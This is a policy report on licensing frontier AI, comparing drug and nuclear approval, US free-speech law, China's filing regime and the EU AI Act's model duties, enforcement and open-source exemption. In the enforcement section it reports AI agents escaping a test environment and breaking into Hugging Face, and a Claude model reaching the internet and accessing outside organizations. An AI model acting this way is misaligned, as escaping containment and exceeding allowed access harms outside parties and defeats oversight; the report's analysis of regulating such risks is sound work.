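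Mark and Scher (2025) explain in *Governing AI R&D* that a company needs a permit to build a nuclear reactor and a license to operate it, much like the separate licenses for training and deployment that Smith described. They also favor the requirement to build in features that prevent accidents, which for AI could mean keeping a model disconnected from outside networks. Critics of licensing cite nuclear power too, because they blame regulation for the industry's decline in the United States. Salvador accepts that the approval process slowed the industry but notes that weak growth in electricity generation may have contributed.

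Reactors and airliners stay in use for decades, so even a long review is short by comparison, but an AI model can be out of date within months. Castro puts the FAA's safety review of a new aircraft at five to nine years.

### Review times and release dates

In a commitment letter, the FDA set a goal of acting on 90 percent of standard new drug applications within 10 months of the filing date, which comes 60 days after submission, for a total of about a year. For priority drugs, the goal is six months from the filing date, or about eight months in total, according to RAPS, a professional society for people in drug and device regulation. Many applications need a second attempt. The FDA approved 68 percent of standard applications and 76 percent of priority applications filed in fiscal 2024 in the first round of review, according to preliminary figures in its performance report. The clinical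 trials before an application can take up to a decade.

Salvador assumed that a developer would release a new generation of models every one or two years. In fall 2026 Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The number of applications waiting at any one time is:

applications waiting = applications per week × weeks per review

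At DeepMind's pace of four models in seven weeks, a year-long review would leave it with about 30 models waiting for approval, and an eight-month review would leave about 20. At the pace Salvador assumed, at most one model would be waiting. To keep DeepMind's queue down to one model, the agency would have to finish each review in about 12 days.

This calculation assumes every release needs a full review. An agency could instead examine an underlying model thoroughly and then check only what changed in later versions. Reviews also tend to speed up as regulators gain experience. According to Salvador, the FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. Many AI tests are automated and can run much faster than a clinical trial.

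The agency would also need to write its rules quickly. Mark and Scher describe the usual process, in which the White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a draft, the public has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office can then take another 90 days. Together these steps can take 240 days, not counting the time to write the rules or answer the comments. They want Congress to let an AI agency skip some of these steps. Congress would have to act in any case, because courts since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) have expected Congress to clearly authorize an agency before it decides questions of great economic or political importance.

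Smith says speed may be the most important quality in a licensing agency. *Check Before Launch*, from the center-left think tank Third Way, suggests that either CAISI or a new kind of private auditor could vet models. More auditors would shorten the queue, though not the time each review takes.

Drug-approval timetables won't work for AI, but that doesn't rule out approval altogether. An agency that tested only major new models, and only for a few dangerous abilities, might finish in weeks, though it would miss more than the FDA does.

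### The free-speech objection

Castro, who writes for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, argues that the comparison with drugs is wrong because AI models are information products, closer to books or software than to medicines. American law generally lets people publish first and punishes fraud or defamation afterward. US courts presume that a rule blocking publication in advance, called a prior restraint, violates the First Amendment.

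Courts have applied this thinking to computer code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but the government required an export license, a tool it used again on Anthropic's models in June 2026. A federal court agreed with him that source code, the text programmers write, was speech. An appeals panel also ruled for him, but its decision never became binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said judges should consider what the code does. A third appeals court, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), accepted that code can be expressive but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

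Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights. Nobody reads trillions of parameters the way engineers read and discuss algorithms, and Mark and Scher liken the weights to object code, the version of a program meant for the machine. If courts agreed, requiring a license to publish weights would not restrict speech.

Mark and Scher believe a license could still survive if courts disagreed. A licensing system that affects speech generally needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government has to justify any refusal. A system that applies regardless of what the speech is about doesn't need those safeguards, and the government only has to show that the rule substantially serves an important interest.

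A test of whether a model gives instructions for making a pathogen might well count as a rule about content, and the government would then have to show that the rule was narrow and served a compelling interest. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government ban training in peaceful conflict resolution for designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. They conclude that requiring approval would probably be lawful. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the race to superintelligence, but the legal argument doesn't depend on that goal.

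The best reply draws on the same safeguards. Under drug-style approval, the company has to prove that its product is safe. If weights are speech, the government might instead have to prove that they are dangerous, which would remove one of the main reasons for requiring a license. A year-long review would also be too slow to count as prompt. The claim that weights express nothing is open to doubt too, because researchers publish weights so that others can study and build on them, and Mark and Scher admit that function and expression are hard to separate in a machine whose function is to produce language.

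A court that treated the release of weights as ordinary publication could apply the much stricter test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. The government would then have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a judge blocked a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. An order against one AI developer could likewise become pointless if another developer released a similar model.

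*Corley* makes it likely that some restriction on publishing weights could survive. But a licensing system with short deadlines that required the government to defend each refusal in court would resemble US merger review more than drug approval.

A license to run an AI service is easier to defend because the government would be regulating a continuing business, and the developer could still publish its research and code. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld a registration requirement for a company selling automated trading software. However, Mark and Scher treat restrictions on access to a service and on the release of weights as the same kind of restraint, and they expect courts to protect text that people create with AI. A service license that depended on a model's political answers would be very hard to defend in court. Congress could therefore find it easier to license closed models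 than open-weight ones, even though closed models are the ones the government can still stop after release.

### China's filing system

China already requires something close to prior approval for public AI services. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in effect since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice covers most public chatbots. The provider tests its model and submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Officials there can run their own tests before passing the application to the national office. The provider has to wait for the regulator to accept the filing before launching the service. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process.

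The Chinese system, unlike "Certified Safe", has a definite pass mark. Under a technical standard from February 2024, providers must draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger test bank, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions. These targets are easy to check because the tests mostly concern the content of answers, including political content. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, declines to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, a refusal that Mark and Scher cite as a true case of AI censorship. A similar test in the United States would almost certainly be unconstitutional.

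The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude companies and research institutions that develop generative AI without offering such a service. A laboratory that only publishes weights therefore doesn't have to file under the measures, but a company that uses those weights to run a public chatbot in China does. Under the 2024 standard, companies that build on someone else's model were also to choose one that had already been filed, so a developer that wants Chinese businesses to use its weights still has a reason to file.

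## The EU AI Act: duties without a license

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have legal duties but do not need approval to train or release a model. The Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. A year later the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them through its AI Office. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to make older models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, comply.

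The Act has separate rules for models and for AI systems, which are the products that companies build on models, such as a chatbot or a tool for ranking job applicants. A few systems need outside approval before they go on sale.

### Two tiers of models

The lower tier covers every general-purpose model on the EU market. The Act defines these as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because this is hard to check, the European Commission provides a rule of thumb. Its *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) counts a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. According to the Commission's FAQ, developers typically use about this much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. By the formula 6 × parameters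 × training tokens, a model of that size would reach 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

The figure is only indicative. A model above it that does one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, can fall outside the definition, and a versatile model can meet the definition even if it is below the figure. The guidelines aren't binding either, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

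The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the lower figure. The Act itself sets this threshold, and the Commission must adjust it as technology changes. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. A developer can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation, but only if it has new reasons.

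The Commission can designate a model for the upper tier if it is as capable as frontier models but was trained with less compute. But the Commission has to notice the model first, because the developer has no duty to tell the Commission about it.

| Duties for every general-purpose model | Further duties for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request | Notify the Commission |
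| Tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do | Evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses |
| Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Report serious incidents |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Protect the model and its hardware from theft and misuse |

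Some open-source models are exempt from some of the duties in the left-hand column, but from none in the right-hand column. Developers in the upper tier must assess risks that include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

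### One closed model, from training to release

Suppose an American company plans a closed model with 500 billion active parameters and wants to train it on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute will be:

6 × 500 billion × 20 trillion = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold a sixth of the way through training, on day 15 of a 90-day run. Under *Article 52*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will meet it. This company can work out before training starts that its model will cross the threshold, so its notice could fall due before day 15 and months before the release.

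In the notification, the company has to show that the model meets the threshold, not that it is safe. At that stage there may be no finished model to test. The company may also use the notification to argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. That argument might work for a developer whose training run produced a mediocre model, but it would be less credible from a company about to advertise its model as the best in the world.

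Making the argument doesn't delay the company's duties. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when the company hears of the decision. The procedure doesn't require the company to pause training while it waits.

The company must then evaluate the model with state-of-the-art tools, look for systemic risks, reduce the ones it finds and protect the model from theft. It must also appoint its EU representative before it puts the model on the market. The Commission counts access through an app or a programming interface as putting a model on the market. It also counts purely internal use if the company needs the model to provide a service to others, or if the use affects the rights of people in the EU.

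After that, the company can release the model without waiting for a fixed period or for the Commission to reply to the notification. If the model later causes a serious incident, the company has to report it, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act requires disclosure and notification and allows for a stop order, but it doesn't require a license.

### The Code of Practice

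A duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks is closer to a principle than to a specific rule. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and delivered to the Commission in July 2025, fills in the detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the safety and security chapter decides in advance how much systemic risk is acceptable, and commits to going ahead with a model only if the company itself judges that the model stays within those limits.

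*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI among the Code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained in 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

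Meta still has every duty in the Act. A developer that doesn't sign the Code has to show that it complies by other means and explain why those means are adequate, and the Commission assesses the explanation. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission promises signatories more trust in its guidelines, while companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and have to answer them in more detail. For the first year, until August 2026, the AI Office also treated signatories that had not yet carried out all their commitments as acting in good faith.

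Signing the Code doesn't guarantee that a company has complied with the law. In some areas of EU law, a manufacturer that follows an official standard gets a "presumption of conformity", so an authority has to show why the product falls short. Following the Code creates no such presumption, as the EU confirmed when it amended the Act in July 2026. The Code is voluntary in the sense that a company can refuse to sign it and stay in the market. A company that refuses mostly loses goodwill and has to justify its own methods, and a developer the size of Meta can manage both.

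### What the Commission can do

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had powers over model developers that Christoph describes as steps of increasing severity. It can demand documents and information. If those are insufficient, or if the scientific panel issues an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code. It can also ask the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

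The legal text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 93*, uses the verb "request" for these last measures, but a developer that ignores the request risks a fine, so it is closer to an order. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. But for a withdrawal, the article requires only that it be "necessary and appropriate". On a literal reading, the Commission could request a model's withdrawal without having evaluated it, although a court might well want to see the evidence.

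The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The two figures are equal at a turnover of:

€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

A startup below that size could therefore face a fine of much more than 3 percent of its turnover. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the 3 percent maximum at over €9 billion.

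The European Commission prefers to talk with developers first and use its formal powers only when talking isn't enough. Its *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls "technical compliance dialogues" the AI Office's "first tool of choice". If a developer offers during these talks to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often settle by changing their behavior without admitting they broke the law.

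Staffing may limit the AI Office more than the law does. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more people to handle enforcement, subject to the 2027 EU budget. Christoph cites a recommendation from the policy group Pour Demain that at least 160 people work on supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

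### What the digital omnibus changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before enforcement began. Its main purpose was to give companies more time to comply with the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Those rules now apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

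The omnibus changed little for models. It left the thresholds, the notification procedure and the power to withdraw a model unchanged. It removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through a binding legal act and instead requires the Commission to publish its assessment of whether the Code is adequate.

The larger change is that, with some exceptions, the AI Office alone now supervises products that companies build on their own models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Where it does, it can inspect a company's premises and impose daily penalties until the company complies. This gives the office more leverage over the leading developers, since most of them sell such products, but also much more work.

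### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, described them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Virkkunen wouldn't name the companies, but said that some developers got no safety questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then a fine.

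In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents running on its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic also reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organizations. On September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

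In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the documents the two companies had volunteered were not enough. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked more questions in November, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

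On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. So in these cases it had used only the mildest of its powers, the request for information.

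An investigation would have to deal with a gap in the Act, whose definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. Both incidents happened during testing, and legal experts told Euronews that the Act might not apply. But people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

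Both readings have support. The exclusion is explicit, but a developer has to notify the Commission of a model it is still training, and the Commission says the risks the developer must assess include those from development. These duties would make little sense if the Act didn't apply to a model until its release. The exclusion would also help the companies less if any of the models involved was already on the market. If the companies' reading prevails, the Act won't cover accidents inside the laboratory, where a developer's newest and least tested models are.

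### Whether this amounts to a license

There is some evidence for calling the Act a license in disguise. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* highlights in its title the power to keep a model off the market. A developer that releases a model against the AI Office's wishes risks a large fine and the loss of its European customers. Because the duties are broad, the safest way to find out whether a model complies is to ask the office that will later judge it. The Commission offered to work with signatories in the first year to "ensure that models can be placed on the EU market without delay", which suggests that some releases might otherwise be late. OpenAI waited for Washington's approval before it released GPT-5.6, which shows that a company may seek approval even when no law requires it.

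The reply is that the model comes out unless the AI Office acts. To intervene, the office has to find a problem, gather evidence and justify a measure that the developer can challenge in court, and it has only a few dozen people to cover all the major developers. It also depends heavily on what those developers tell it. In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaign groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They urge the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

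The omnibus contains a real license, but it covers some high-risk AI systems and not the models underneath them. These systems, at present mostly biometric ones such as facial recognition, need an assessment by an outside body before they go on sale. When the AI Office supervises such a system, it is responsible for having the assessment done, and the company cannot sell the system until it passes.

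The record so far also supports the reply. About three months passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the Commission's specific questions, and a formal investigation might not open until January. Political pressure may slow the harsher measures further. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. A developer deciding whether to release a model in Europe has to take the Commission seriously, but it is hard to argue that the developer needs the Commission's permission.

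The Commission probably cannot stop a model before its release, as a licensing authority could. Restricting, withdrawing and recalling all apply to a model already on the market, and the exclusion for research and development also suggests that the Commission must wait for release. This limit matters most for open-weight models, because the Commission could not use its strongest power until people had begun downloading the weights.

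## The EU AI Act's open-source exemption

The AI Act exempts developers of some open-source models from three administrative duties. Under Article 53(2), they don't have to keep technical documentation for the AI Office about how they trained and tested the model, or write separate documentation for companies that build products on it. Under Article 54(6), developers based outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there.

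The European Commission's *Article 53* leaves two other duties in place. An open-source developer still needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. It must also publish a summary of its training content, using a template from the AI Office.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain this division. Open models help research and innovation, and anyone can examine their weights and architecture, so the Commission sees less need for documentation. But published weights reveal little about the training data or whether the developer had the right to use that data.

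The first part of this reasoning is weaker than the second. Outsiders can test a published model, but they can't see how the developer tested it or how much computing power was used to train it. Technical documentation normally covers both. Training compute also determines whether the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and therefore whether the exemption applies. The exemption thus removes a routine record of the figure needed to check whether a model qualifies for it. The AI Office can still ask for the figure if it suspects that it needs to.

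### The three conditions

To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source software license, not charge for it, and publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use.

The software license has to let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. Some common terms are compatible with this and others are not:

| Term in the software license | Can the model still qualify? |
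|---|---|
| Users must credit the original developer | Yes |
| Users must share modified versions on the same terms | Yes |
| Users may not apply the model in ways that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights | Yes, if the limits are proportionate and objective |
| Only research or non-commercial use is allowed | No |
| Users may not redistribute the model | No |
| Companies above a certain number of users need separate permission | No |
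| Certain commercial uses need a separate license | No |

Meta's license for Llama 3.1 does not meet the exemption's requirements because of its clause on companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Very few companies are that large, but the clause disqualifies every model Meta releases on those terms, including the small ones.

A developer can fail the condition against charging even when some people use its model without paying. It fails if it offers the model free to academics but charges businesses, or if people can use the model only on the developer's own website, where they see paid advertisements. Collecting users' personal data in return for access also counts as payment, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security. But the developer may sell optional support or a premium version, as long as the basic model stays free.

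The published information must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what a company needs to build it into a product. The developer doesn't have to release its training code or training data. On this point the Act requires less than the Open Source Initiative's definition, and it also allows safety restrictions that would trouble a strict open-source advocate. The exemption is still much narrower than one for all open-weight models.

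Uploading a model to Hugging Face doesn't by itself meet the exemption's conditions. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), which examined how publishers on that platform refer to the Act, suggests that some of them may wrongly rely on the exemption. It cites earlier research that fewer than half the models there came with a model card, the document that usually describes what a model does. Publishers who mention the Act often claim in a few sentences that they comply, or pass the responsibility to users, without explaining how the requirements were met. Wrongful reliance on the exemption is only a guess about why so many publishers don't report on compliance. Many models on the platform are also too small or too specialized to count as general-purpose, so their publishers would have no duties under these rules.

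### Where the exemption ends

The exemption in Article 53(2) does not cover models with systemic risk. The developer of such a model must meet all three of the exempted duties, as well as the extra duties for the most capable models, whatever the model's license allows.

This cutoff follows from the reasons for the exemption. Openness can replace some paperwork about a model, but it doesn't make the model less useful to someone planning a cyberattack. In *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?*, the law firm Slaughter and May likewise notes that open release is not enough to reduce the risks of the most powerful models.

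The extra duties last for the model's whole life, which in the Commission's view starts with the main training run and continues through its use. A developer that has published the weights can carry out only some of them:

| Duty | What the developer can still do after publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Test its own copy, and perhaps popular modified versions, but not every version in use |
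| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Study new risks, warn users and publish a safer version, but not change or delete existing copies |
| Report serious incidents | Report the ones it hears about, since it can't see how people use their copies |
| Protect the model from theft | Nothing for the published weights, because anyone may already take them |

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observes that the Code of Practice recognizes how hard it is to monitor open-weight models after release. The Code encourages developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that use the model. Developers that sign the Code have to protect a model's weights only until they publish them.

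The decision to publish an open-weight model therefore matters far more than the decision to launch a closed one as a service. Before publishing, the developer has to judge what could be done with the model after others remove its safeguards. The developer also can't cite those safeguards to avoid the systemic-risk category, because under the guidelines, planned or existing protections are not a reason to exclude a model.

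### Three models and the 10²⁵ threshold

The approximation from the start of the report (6 × parameters × training tokens) shows which models lose the exemption. The first example is a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the developer could use the exemption. The figures are roughly those of Llama 3.1 70B, which is disqualified only by its software license. Llama 3.1 405B used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the threshold, so Meta would still have every duty even if it released the model under the most permissive software license.

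DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek's V3 was trained with a third of the threshold compute and less than a tenth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Yet V3 beat the Llama model on most of the tests DeepSeek reported and came close to the best closed models at the time.

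The Commission's guidelines give the formula for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. For V3, only the active parameters should be counted. Applying the formula to all 671 billion would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and put the model in the wrong category.

V3 shows that training compute is a poor guide to a model's capabilities when one developer trains far more efficiently than another, which weakens the case for a compute threshold. A developer can also lower a model's compute count by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Under the guidelines, the compute used to train the larger model doesn't count toward the smaller one's total.

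A more recent DeepSeek model is much harder to classify. According to Trilogy AI's *The Gap Closes Again*, V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens. The formula gives:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is 3 percent below the threshold. But the legal total also includes later training to improve the model and the compute used to generate any training data that the developer keeps private. DeepSeek has said that later training for an earlier model, V3.2, used more than 10 percent as much compute as the main training. If the same is true of V4-Pro, the model is over the threshold. The guidelines let developers' estimates be off by up to 30 percent, so an honest developer could report a figure on either side of the threshold.

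### Whether designation has filled the gap

DeepSeek's success prompted EU policymakers to consider changing the threshold, according to Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

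Changing the threshold wouldn't solve the problem. A higher threshold would exclude more efficiently trained models, as it would under a licensing regime, and one low enough to include DeepSeek-V3 would also cover many weaker models.

The Act addresses this by letting the Commission designate models, a power it has had since August 2, 2025, a year before it could impose fines. By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have publicly confirmed any designation, so the power has not visibly solved the problem.

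Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, is an obvious candidate for designation. AKE Group's *China* (2026) reports that Moonshot released the 2.8-trillion-parameter open-weight model on July 16, 2026. Independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several combined benchmarks, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot already had to notify the Commission if it trained K3 with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and if it used less, K3 is the kind of model lawmakers created designation for.

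But designation can come too late for open-weight models. The duties begin only when the Commission informs the developer of its decision. If the developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission is likely to learn how capable the model is only after release, when the developer can no longer do much about copies already downloaded.

Designation also applies only to general-purpose models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines ESM3, a model that generates proteins. Such a model could lower the barriers to making a biological weapon, but the paper concludes that the current rules don't seem to allow the Commission to classify ESM3 as a systemic risk. It attributes this to ambiguities in the Act and the Commission's narrow reading of them. The guidelines' rule of thumb covers models that generate language, images or video, but not proteins.

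### Fine-tuning and the one-third rule

People who download open weights often train them further, and the Act doesn't say when this makes them responsible for the result. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines suggest that a company modifying someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

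For Llama 3.1 405B, the limit is:

3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A company would have to train the full model on more than 5 trillion further tokens to reach the limit. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly one five-hundred-thousandth of the limit. Someone can remove a model's safeguards with a similarly small amount of data, and the rule of thumb would not make that person a provider.

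The Commission chose a relative limit because the same training data takes more compute to train on with a bigger model. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. A modifier that passes the limit has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the safety duties.

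The Commission accepts that few modifications are this large today. It defends the limit mainly by arguing that only a change of this size would alter a model significantly and in ways the original developer couldn't reasonably foresee. This implies that the original developer should foresee smaller changes, including attempts to remove safeguards, when it assesses the model before release. That is a heavy responsibility, but the developer is better placed to test for such changes than the thousands of people who will download the model.

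The rule leaves a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose DeepSeek did stop at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP with V4-Pro, and another company then trained the model further with 2 × 10²⁴. The total would be about 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. But the second company would have used only a fifth of the original compute, so it wouldn't be the provider, and DeepSeek isn't responsible for training by others. Under this rule of thumb, nobody would have to assess the new model's systemic risks. The rule is only indicative, though, and the Commission could depart from it if it decided that the modification had changed the model significantly.

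### Views from open-source and safety groups

In July 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and several other organizations asked them to let developers share open-source AI components in public repositories without taking on the duties of a product maker, and to keep the duties for general-purpose models proportionate. The organizations partly got what they asked for. The guidelines treat the developer that uploads a model as its provider, not the website that hosts it, but the upload can still count as putting the model on the EU market.

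Once the rules applied, attention moved to compliance. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide on Hugging Face's community blog, helps developers work out whether they have duties and how to meet them. According to the guide, work done purely for research can fall outside the rules altogether.

For a small open-source laboratory, the duties that remain may be harder to meet than those the exemption removes. A laboratory that already publishes a good technical report has done much of the documentation that the exemption waives, but the training-data summary it must still publish could invite lawsuits from copyright holders. Large developers also seem uneasy about the summary. An official said in March 2026 that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including through the training-data summary (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would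 like companies to be more active on compliance*).

Safety groups mostly criticize the release of capable models, and much less the missing paperwork. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels want developers to open a model in stages, and only with credible evidence that they can manage its risks. They point out that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. They also doubt that license restrictions help much, since people allegedly used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban.

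Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they don't take this as evidence of safety. They propose going further than the Act by making whether a model can be released openly depend on a risk assessment, with no preset compute threshold.

*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, calls the exemption and its cutoff "sensible" and argues that the law's real weakness is enforcement. It recommends that the AI Office test models' hacking skills itself instead of relying on what developers declare.

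This diagnosis seems better. Restoring the exempted paperwork would give the AI Office more information about models below the threshold and help it decide which ones to designate. But it wouldn't oblige anyone to make those models safer, and it wouldn't help with copies already in circulation.

### Chinese open-weight developers

Under the Act, a Chinese company that puts a model on the EU market has the same duties as Meta or Mistral and can use the same exemption. If it qualifies, it doesn't need a representative in the EU, so the AI Office may have nobody there to contact about its remaining duties.

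*DeepSeek*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, predicted that deciding the status of DeepSeek's R1 model would be one of the AI Office's first important interpretations of the Act. R1 probably qualifies for the exemption. DeepSeek released it under the MIT License, a standard software license that allows almost any use. It built R1 on its V3 model, and the additional training would have had to use twice as much compute as V3's training to push R1 over the threshold.

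The AI Office is nonetheless closely monitoring DeepSeek over possible government surveillance, military uses and misuse by others, according to an internal document described in MLex's *China’s DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks*. It is unclear whether the monitoring has led to formal action, because the Commission didn't publish the full list of companies that received its August requests for information, as Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) notes.

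EU agencies have been testing Chinese models on secure infrastructure, according to Ofonagoro (2026), in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*. Chang (2026), in *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models*, says the aim is to learn what different technologies can and can't do as the EU strengthens its defenses against AI-related cyber risks. The results could also give the Commission evidence for a designation.

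European companies are using these models too. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) reports that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-management software, and that low costs and fear of losing access to American models are pushing other companies toward Chinese models. The article also wrongly states that frontier Chinese models with 70 billion or more parameters always have the full systemic-risk duties. The Act has no such rule, and the 70-billion-parameter example above is well below the compute threshold.

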